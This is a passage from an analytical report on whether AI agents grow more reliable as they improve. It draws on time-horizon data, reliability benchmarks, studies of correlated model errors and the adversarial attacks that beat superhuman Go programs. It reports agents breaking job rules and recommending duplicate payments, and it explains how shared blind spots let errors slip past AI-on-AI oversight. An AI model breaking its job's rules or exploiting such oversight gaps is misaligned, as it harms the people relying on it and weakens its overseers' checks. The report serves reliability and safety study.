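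Srivastava and Sah's example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and the system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before people halted it. Srivastava and Sah calculate that quick halt triggers and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. These estimates are unreliable because Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% chance of failure from a single case that they picked because it failed. But the case shows how much the second factor matters, because a person entering the same wrong orders by hand could not have lost money nearly as fast.

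Suppose the bank's agents do 10,000 tasks a year and fail at 5% of them. Checks miss 2% of the failures, and each missed failure costs $5,000, so the bank expects to lose $50,000 a year from ten missed failures. Then the agents' horizon grows tenfold and, as in the case where *β* = 1, the bank gives them tasks ten times as large. The failure rate is still 5%, but each missed failure now costs $50,000. If the bank still does 10,000 tasks a year, its expected loss rises to $500,000, and the checks would have to miss only 0.2% of failures to bring it back to $50,000. If instead the bank has no more work than before, it needs just 1,000 of the larger tasks, and its expected loss stays at $50,000. So in this case total risk rises only if better AI leads people to automate more work in total.

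Srivastava and Sah assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how automated the system is. They note that this could be wrong if, for example, automated systems handle so many more decisions that they run into more rare cases. The counterargument implies another reason to doubt the assumption, since an operator who trusts automation more may also give it harder tasks.

Correlated failures need separate treatment because they can do more damage than the same average number of independent failures. If 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year. If they all run the same model and it has one hidden flaw, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other year. The average is ten a year in both cases. But the average damage per failure is much higher in the second case, because no healthy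 banks are left to take over the failed banks' payments, as they could if only ten had failed.

### Testing the constant-hazard assumption

In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance that something that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. If this rate stays constant, as Ord assumes, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds four times in five, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, reported that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so most models had ratios below the predicted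 0.32.

The gap looks larger for newer models. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. The pattern is similar for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the newer suite. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave its 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with the formula's prediction of almost four hours.

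Some of this gap comes from how METR fits its curves. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy ones flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A version that gives every model's curve the same steepness predicted unseen results best. After a correction for errors in the human completion times, it puts Opus 4.6's horizons at 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of about a fifth. The gap is therefore probably real but smaller than the headline figures suggest, and the ratio of a tenth is weak evidence that newer models have become less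 dependable relative to their 50% horizons.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Within that range, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its horizon a lot, and the 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 is just inside that range.

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

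S = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With *k* = 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. With *k* below 1, an agent's risk of failing at any moment falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to what METR measured.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the hazard were constant within each task, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that constant hazards that differ between tasks could have produced METR's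 standard curve exactly if its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, two attempts at the same one will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, that figure rises to 50%. METR's data fit the second explanation better. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent and had the chances of success that METR's curve predicts. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

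Zhao used such repeated attempts to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no model for which it clearly declines. It seemed to rise for the five strongest models on the original suite, but this result disappears on the newer suite when the analysis includes only tasks with timed human attempts, and it depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Zhao left much of the mathematics and code to AI assistants, though he says he checked the results himself.

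*How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* gives more direct evidence because it varied the length of the same kind of task. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success tended to stay high up to some length and then drop suddenly, and strong models were almost perfect until that point. So Ord's original idea may describe single kinds of task fairly well even though it fails for METR's mixed set. The sudden drops are more worrying for robustness, because an operator who gradually enlarges tasks would see no warning before the failures begin.

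### What the gap means for high-reliability work

Most of the bank's work needs far better than 80% success, but METR publishes no 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Any horizon for a success rate above about 80% is therefore an extrapolation that depends heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies less than 40 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that the Weibull curve's estimates are a twentieth of those from METR's own curve, although the two fit the data about equally well.

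The objection's result for fixed tasks still holds under the new curve, but it is weaker. With *k* = 0.6, an agent whose horizon grows from one hour to sixteen reaches a success rate of 88% on the one-hour task, instead of 96%. The main result of the operator model also holds. With *β* = 1, the operator chooses the same failure rate at every level of capability, as long as success depends only on *t/T*. The early data supported that condition. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207.

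For an operator, the greater danger is using the wrong curve. Suppose an operator uses the same agent with the twelve-hour horizon, with *β* = 1 and *c* = 9, and assumes a constant hazard. The operator hands over 54-minute tasks and expects 5% of them to fail. If the Weibull curve is right, 14% fail, and the operator loses money because its break-even failure rate is 10%. An operator who knew the true curve would hand over tasks of only 14 minutes, of which 6% would fail. People who judge capability by the 50% horizon and guess the rest of the curve may give AI work that is several times too large for the reliability they need.

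The consistency of AI agents could help operators avoid failures. If an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of the same length, an operator who could tell them apart in advance could assign it only the tasks it can do and see very few failures. The same consistency makes a second attempt a weak safeguard, just as a second copy of the model is a weak check on the bank's payments.

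Checking the work in stages can help more. Suppose an agent with an eight-hour horizon and a constant hazard faces an eight-hour task. It succeeds 50% of the time, and cutting the task into eight one-hour parts changes nothing by itself, because all eight must still be right. But if the bank checks each part and has the agent redo it until it passes, the whole task succeeds 93% of the time, assuming the check accepts all good work and misses one faulty attempt in ten. This is the most practical form of the objection, since a good engineer gains reliability from the design of the work as well as from personal skill. It requires a task that someone can divide and a check that can recognise a faulty part. METR picks its long tasks because they are hard to divide.

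METR's tasks all come with such a check. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam, a commentator, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. If so, an operator who chooses task sizes from published horizons will overestimate its margin most on the messy work that is hardest to check.

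## What measurements show about reliability as models improve

Most of METR's tasks are technical work that a program can score, so they are a poor guide to how well AI would do in a personnel office or a school. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers from across the American economy grade AI's attempts at parts of their own jobs. Other researchers have measured whether AI systems succeed again at tasks they have done before, whether their errors are random, and whether different models make the same mistakes.

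### Average success at ordinary work

Mertens and colleagues at MIT started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. They used one AI model to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and another to write realistic examples of them. They then collected answers to these examples from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to the same example from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager could use the answer unedited, though it only just meets the requirements. The July 2026 version of the study has more than 60,000 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

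Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Newer models did better than older ones. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. In the study's first version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues used about 17,000 ratings and estimated that success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65% over the same period, with the failure rate halving every 2.4 to 3.2 years. The July estimates are better because they use more than three times as many ratings.

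These results are good evidence that AI becomes more reliable at fixed tasks, because workers graded old and new models on the same kinds of work. They also show that success depends little on the length of the task. Making tasks ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep. The table shows what each slope would mean for a model that succeeds at 70% of 90-minute tasks.

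| Length of task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 75% | 87% |
| 90 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| 15 hours | 64% | 44% |

The flat MIT curve poses a problem for both sides of the debate. In the MIT data, the length of task that models complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. If people use up the gains from better AI by giving it harder work, as the counterargument holds, they would have to hand over tasks about twenty times as long each year to keep the failure rate from falling.

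Short tasks are not very safe either, which is a problem for the objection. Even the best models in the study reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. An operator who needs 90%, like the one in the previous section's model, could not get it by assigning shorter tasks.

It is unclear how far to trust the flat curve. Workers estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite right answers and most office work does not. But computer and mathematical jobs in their data have about as flat a slope as the average, so the subject of the work can't be the full explanation.

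The format of the test may also have flattened the curve. Each example had to include all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models had to answer in no more than 700. Even if a worker correctly says that preparing a factory's safety audit takes two days, a 700-word answer can't contain two days of steps that depend on each other, and the counterargument is that those dependencies cause the trouble. So the study is strong evidence about self-contained written work but weak evidence about complex projects.

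The July version projects that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 for work that is just good enough to use. The March version projected 80% to 95% by 2029. Mertens and colleagues treat such projections as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow. Even at 97%, about one answer in 33 would need more work. The study measured reliability but not robustness, because the models received everything they needed in a tidy prompt.

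### Repeating the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or could fail at any task. An operator can learn to avoid the tasks that an agent always fails.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study that separates robustness to faults, to changes of environment and to changes of prompt, also measured consistency, which is how often agents get the same result in repeated runs. The study treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are robustness, which has roughly the same meaning as in this report, predictability and safety. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm that does.

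The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data.

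For each task, they calculated consistency as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average scores were low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.

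Agents looked more consistent in METR's data, where repeated attempts at a task usually had the same result. But METR's tasks take humans anywhere from seconds to many hours, so many are probably so easy or so hard for any particular agent that it will get the same result every time.

Results on the other measures were mixed:

| What the Princeton researchers measured | How newer models compared with older ones |
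|---|---|
| Same result in repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Success when tools fail or data formats change | Already high for most models |
| Success when the request has different wording | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration: an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination: an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong | Better on τ-bench, no better or worse on GAIA |
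| Obeying the rules of the airline | Clear improvement |

Any fallback that relies on people needs an agent with good discrimination (lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong) as well as good calibration (confidence that matches its success rate). An agent that gets 90% of payments right and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bank choose which payments a person should check. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong.

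The results for tool failures and data formats favour the objection. The bank's bad morning began with dates in a new format, and most of the agents handled such changes well. However, the researchers say they tested only a limited range of disturbances and left out some that agents often meet in practice, such as reorganised databases and new versions of the software that agents connect to. The tests changed the form of the data without changing its meaning, whereas the bank also received every payment twice.

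GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, which allows a rough test of the counterargument. If fragility depends on how complex a task is relative to the agent's skill, disturbances should do more damage on the harder levels. The researchers found no clear pattern like this. Agents that coped with disturbances on easy tasks generally coped on hard ones too, which suggests that robustness may depend more on how developers build and train a model. This is only weak evidence against the counterargument, because most scores for faults and formats were too high to leave much room for a difference.

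Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, success rates rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers think this may be because GAIA is more open-ended, since an agent that misreads a question has many more ways to go wrong on the open web than in an airline's booking system.

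They also answer a version of the objection, that models will become reliable automatically once they are capable enough. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as AI improves, so that models will remain far from perfect on them. This is the counterargument applied to benchmarks, and it has the same weakness, because a bank can keep its agents on the old, easier work even as the tests get harder.

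The study has potentially important limits, since it covers two sets of tasks, tests only one way of connecting the models to their tools in each, and relies on an AI model to judge whether agents broke the rules. Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. When the researchers included the 24 faulty airline tasks, agents appeared more overconfident because the answer key marked some of their correct solutions as wrong.

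Agents also often fail to repeat a success in more recent tests. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a November 2026 test built around emails, calendars, receipts and other personal records. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement.

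ShellBench also showed that results depend on the environment, meaning the software through which a model reaches its data and tools. One of Meta's models scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another. The environment mattered more for more capable models. If this pattern holds elsewhere, agents have become more sensitive to their environment as they have grown more capable, although this may only be because capable models gain more from good tools.

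Results on very easy questions give the objection more support. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary questions about text and images, which test whether a model gets simple things right every time. Google, which makes some of the leading models, reports significant progress over the previous six months.

But a model can be consistent and wrong, as it would be if it answered "yes" to every false claim. The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes an experiment by Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor at Washington State University, and his colleagues. They took 719 hypotheses from business research and asked free versions of ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. The share that ChatGPT got right all ten times rose from 66.3% in 2024 to 72.9% in 2025. However, it recognised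 only 13.6% of the unsupported hypotheses in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. Suppose the correct fee for a bank transfer is $100, and the bank asks two agents to calculate it many times. One agent always answers $110. The other answers $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Each answer is $10 off, so the average squared error is 100 for both agents. But the errors have different structures, which a standard formula in statistics separates:

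error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an agent's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The agent that always answers $110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, while the agent that alternates has no bias and a variance of 100. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

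incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 for the constant agent and 1 for the alternating one. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers apply a version of the same split to the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, since models reason for longer about hard questions. But even on the same question, a model's errors were more random when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same.

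Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became less incoherent as models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

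Incoherence can rise while random error falls, because it measures the share of total error that comes from variance. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10 on hard questions, so its total error is 40 and its incoherence is 25%. A larger model might have a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 5, so its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 50%. Incoherence doubled even though variance halved, because squared bias fell faster. The researchers saw bias fall faster than variance on the hardest questions, and again in a simplified experiment where they trained small models of increasing size to imitate a step-by-step method for solving a mathematical problem.

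Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will tend to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That prediction fits the kind of harm the counterargument describes. But averaging reduces random errors, which helps the objection. If the bank averages many answers from the alternating agent, it will get close to $100, while averaging a thousand answers from the constant agent will still give $110. In an experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged.

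Combining several attempts works when an agent can try again before its action takes effect. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for many actions in the world because they are often irreversible. The bank can have an agent calculate a fee ten times and combine the results, but it can't do the same when sending a payment. Random errors are also hard to find in advance, since an agent may pass a test and later fail the same task.

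All this evidence comes from questions and tasks with known right answers, and 32 billion parameters is small for a current model. The researchers did not investigate what causes the incoherence. They expect bias to eventually dominate where developers set the wrong training goal, because better models would pursue that goal more accurately. A faulty specification could have the same effect at the bank, because better agents would follow it more faithfully.

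### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a second model to check the first can catch systematic errors, but only if the two models make different errors, and there is evidence that better models have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened substantially more often if both models were accurate, if they came from the same developer, or if they shared a base architecture. A company can choose models from different developers, but it can't avoid the effect of accuracy without choosing less accurate models.

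*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, studies the same problem using a measure that also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. This measure, like the simpler one, corrects for accuracy, so two models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. Hägele and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that errors become more alike as models grow larger and more capable.

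Some invented figures show why this weakens the use of AI to check AI. Suppose two models separately read each unusual payment and choose one of four ways to handle it, and the bank stops the payment if they disagree. An error then gets through only if both models are wrong in the same way:

undetected errors = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong choice, given that both are wrong)

- **Older models.** Each is wrong on 20% of payments, independently of the other, so both are wrong on 4%. They pick among the three wrong choices at random and agree a third of the time. About 1.3% of payments go wrong without anyone noticing.
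- **Newer models that fail independently.** Each is wrong on 10%, so both are wrong on 1%. They still agree a third of the time, and undetected errors fall to about 0.3%.
- **Newer models with shared blind spots.** Each is wrong on 10%, but they tend to fail on the same payments, so both are wrong on 4%. They make the same wrong choice 60% of the time, and 2.4% of payments go wrong unnoticed.

In the last case, each model makes half as many errors as before, but almost twice as many errors get past the check. A bank that looked only at each model's accuracy would think its payments had become safer.

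However similar two models are, their undetected errors can never outnumber the errors one of them makes alone. If the newer models were each wrong on only 1% of payments, at most 1% of payments could contain an undetected error. Shared mistakes can cancel the benefit of a second model, but they can't leave the bank worse off than if it used one model without a check, unless the check leads it to drop other precautions.

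At least part of the measured correlation may arise without the models sharing a particular defect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract more accurate models. If two good models can both rule out two implausible options on a four-option question, only one wrong answer remains, so they will choose the same one whenever both err. This explanation would make little difference to the bank, because its check fails whenever the models agree on a wrong answer.

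Checks that don't rely on AI models can catch mistakes the models share. A simple rule that blocks a second payment with the same reference number will catch a duplicate even if every AI model misses it. An AI engineer could write many such rules, so the evidence on shared mistakes undermines the popular safeguard of having AI models check each other, but not safeguards like these.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies

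The board game Go provides the clearest case of a system that far exceeds human ability but still fails badly in unusual conditions. By 2022, Go programs had been beating the best human players for several years, and KataGo was one of the strongest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it at settings where it plays better than any person.

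The attacking programs won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well in the usual sense. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. The strategy also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training against them. This is the kind of correlated failure that a bank would hope to avoid by buying its models from different developers.

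Go is a fixed task because its rules don't change, and KataGo had become better at it than any human. It was also extremely reliable by ordinary measures. If one opponent in 10,000 had used the strategy that beat it, its average win rate would have dropped by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would have noticed. This qualifies the claim that fixed tasks get safer with capability, because a system can become more reliable at a fixed task and still have a serious weakness that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

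Defenders of the objection can reply that Wang and colleagues found the weakness with an automated search, and that skilled AI engineers could run the same kind of search before releasing a system. That is a good reason to expect them to find more flaws, but removing the flaws may be harder. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

KataGo's 97% loss rate came against attackers who searched for its worst case, so it doesn't show how often AI systems in general fail in unusual conditions. Server failures and new date formats aren't chosen to make a system fail. KataGo also only plays Go and can't inspect or rewrite its own software, as an AI engineer might. The result applies most directly to work where somebody gains from making the system fail, such as the bank's fraud screening, where criminals can keep trying new approaches until one gets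 through.

### Which side the results favour

The strongest support for the objection comes from the MIT study, in which success rates rose across a wide range of written work. Agents in the Princeton tests also broke fewer rules and became better calibrated, and most could already handle failed tools and changed formats. On the hardest questions in Hägele and colleagues' study, larger models still made fewer errors. All of these results concern fixed tasks, where the objection was already strongest.

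The results on consistency, shared mistakes and Go support the counterargument's conclusion that fragility persists as capability grows, but they give much less support to its explanation. KataGo's task never became more complex, and the agents in the Princeton study were inconsistent on tasks that stayed the same. Robustness in that study also had no clear relation to task difficulty. These findings fit better with a third view, that robustness improves when developers work on it directly and otherwise may not. The Princeton researchers suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, though the companies keep their methods secret.

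None of these studies followed the tasks that people actually hand over as AI improves, so they can't settle whether frontier tasks get safer. The MIT data suggest that for the counterargument to hold in written work, those tasks would have to get twenty times longer every year, which is a demanding requirement. The required growth would be much lower for work where reliability falls far more steeply with task length, as it does in METR's data.

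## Whether the tasks given to AI grow as fast as its capability

The counterargument depends on people giving AI more complex work as it becomes more capable. The operator in the earlier model did this because larger tasks paid better, but the numbers were invented. Researchers who study accidents described the same habit in armies and hospitals long before AI agents existed, and since 2025 Anthropic has published figures on the work people give its models.

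### The law of stretched systems

In the 1990s Lawrence Hirschhorn, who studied organisations, proposed that "every system always operates at its capacity" (quoted in Cook and Rasmussen, 2005, *Going solid*). When a new technology improves the system, people stretch it until it is at capacity again. David Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the law of stretched systems. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, applies the law to improvements made for any reason, so even a change meant to make work safer ends up making it faster or more intense. If AI agents halved the time the bank needs to process a payment, the law implies that the bank would promise faster payments or take on more of them instead of keeping the spare time for checking.

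Woods takes his main example from a review of the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the equipment used in the war was supposed to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders used almost all of it to demand more work, done faster and in more complicated ways. Woods thinks the same passage could describe health care or air traffic control. He adds that skilled staff usually find ways to cope with the extra difficulty, which hides it from the designers, and that reviewers blame human error when those methods occasionally fail.

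In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that programming had been a mild problem when there were a few weak computers, and had become a gigantic one now that machines were more than a thousand times as powerful. Society's ambitions for them had grown in proportion. But he also set out a vision in which, before the 1970s ended, programmers would build, at a few per cent of the cost and almost without bugs, the kind of systems they were then struggling with. Both sides of the present debate could quote him, because he hoped a fixed task would get easier but complained that the hardest tasks being attempted had grown with the machines.

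Cook and Rasmussen describe what stretching does to a hospital. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse rang the recovery room to say that her patient was coming, but it was full. One patient there should have gone to intensive care, but the bed he needed was occupied by someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed that patient needed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The wait for this relative was therefore holding up an operating theatre. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks, with senior managers deciding moment by moment which patient could move where. In another case, doctors cancelled an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic, because the intensive care bed they had counted on did not become free.

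"Going solid" is nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler filling completely with water. A boiler with some steam in it is manageable, but a full one suddenly behaves differently and is hard to control. Empty beds give a hospital the same slack that steam gives a boiler. Cook and Rasmussen say that better management and information systems let hospitals run with fewer empty beds, which could improve their finances but tightly coupled their departments. The technology worked as intended, but it made the hospitals more fragile because they used the whole improvement to increase efficiency.

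### Why organisations drift towards accidents

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation in 1997. His model, which Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* explains for software engineers, treats an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three limits. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from overwork, and both pushes move the organisation towards accidents, although nobody intends this.

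Nobody knows exactly where accidents begin until one happens, so organisations set a limit short of the danger. The gap is their safety margin. Eventually someone exceeds the limit in a busy week and nothing bad happens. The limit then looks too cautious, and people start to exceed it regularly, which Cook and Rasmussen call marginal creep. After a painful, well-publicised accident, organisations usually tighten the limit, but it gradually loosens again over years without one.

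Hollnagel gives an example of how reasonable each step can look. Air traffic controllers have standard phrases meant to prevent misunderstandings. One standard clearance takes 4.7 seconds to say in full and 3.0 seconds in the shortened form controllers actually use. Each arriving aircraft needs about 14 transmissions, so with 50 arrivals an hour a controller's frequency carries about 700. Saving one second on each frees more than 11 minutes an hour. Controllers gain that time every day, whereas any extra misunderstanding might cause trouble once in many years.

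The objection is right that better technology can put more distance between an organisation and the point where accidents begin. In Rasmussen's model, however, the same two pressures then push the organisation back towards that point. Cook and Rasmussen predicted this for hospital computer systems, and thought marginal creep might cancel the systems' safety benefits. Europe's plan for air traffic control in 2020 set targets of three times the capacity, ten times the safety and half the cost, and Hollnagel asks whether anyone could achieve all of these at once.

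Woods generalises the law of stretched systems from observational studies, and Cook and Rasmussen remark that there are few research results on how close organisations run to their limits. Nobody in this literature has measured what share of an improvement people use up, and the counterargument depends on that share. Suppose the bank's agents become ten times as capable. In the earlier model, the failure rate stays the same if the bank gives them tasks ten times as large, but roughly halves if the tasks are only five times as large, and the bank has stretched its system in both cases. The cases studied may also be unrepresentative, because accident researchers have more reason to visit a hospital that has run out of beds than one with beds to spare.

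The word "every" is too strong. Cook and Rasmussen themselves describe high-reliability organisations, which keep their limits nearly fixed and whose staff agree on how close they are working to those limits. Their examples are two heavily regulated industries, American commercial aviation and nuclear power. It seems safest to treat the law as describing a pressure that most organisations face and some resist.

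### What people hand over to AI

The best recent figures come from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the average difficulty of the work rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5. A typical task at 3.2 was finding out why a program couldn't load one of its modules, and one at 3.8 was building a system that stores frequently used data for quick access. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Planning and design grew from 1% of the work to 10%.

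The engineers described handing over simple tasks first and harder ones as they came to trust the results. One compared it to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. Most kept high-level design for themselves, but many said the boundary kept changing. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, which is consistent with people using more capable AI to take on more work. But that share includes documentation, tests and tidying up bad code, which can make software more robust.

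Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works between a user's message and its next stop, including for users outside Anthropic. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates what the work in each of about 400,000 sessions would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

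Testing the premise requires comparing these changes with the growth in capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon at about four months, and the last column of the table shows how much the time horizon would grow over each period at that rate.

| What Anthropic measured | Period | Growth | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input, own staff | Feb–Aug 2025 | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
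| Longest one in a thousand stretches of work | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | about 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Typical stretch of work | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | almost none | 1.7 times |
| Estimated price of an average session's work | Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | 1.27 times | 2.8 times |

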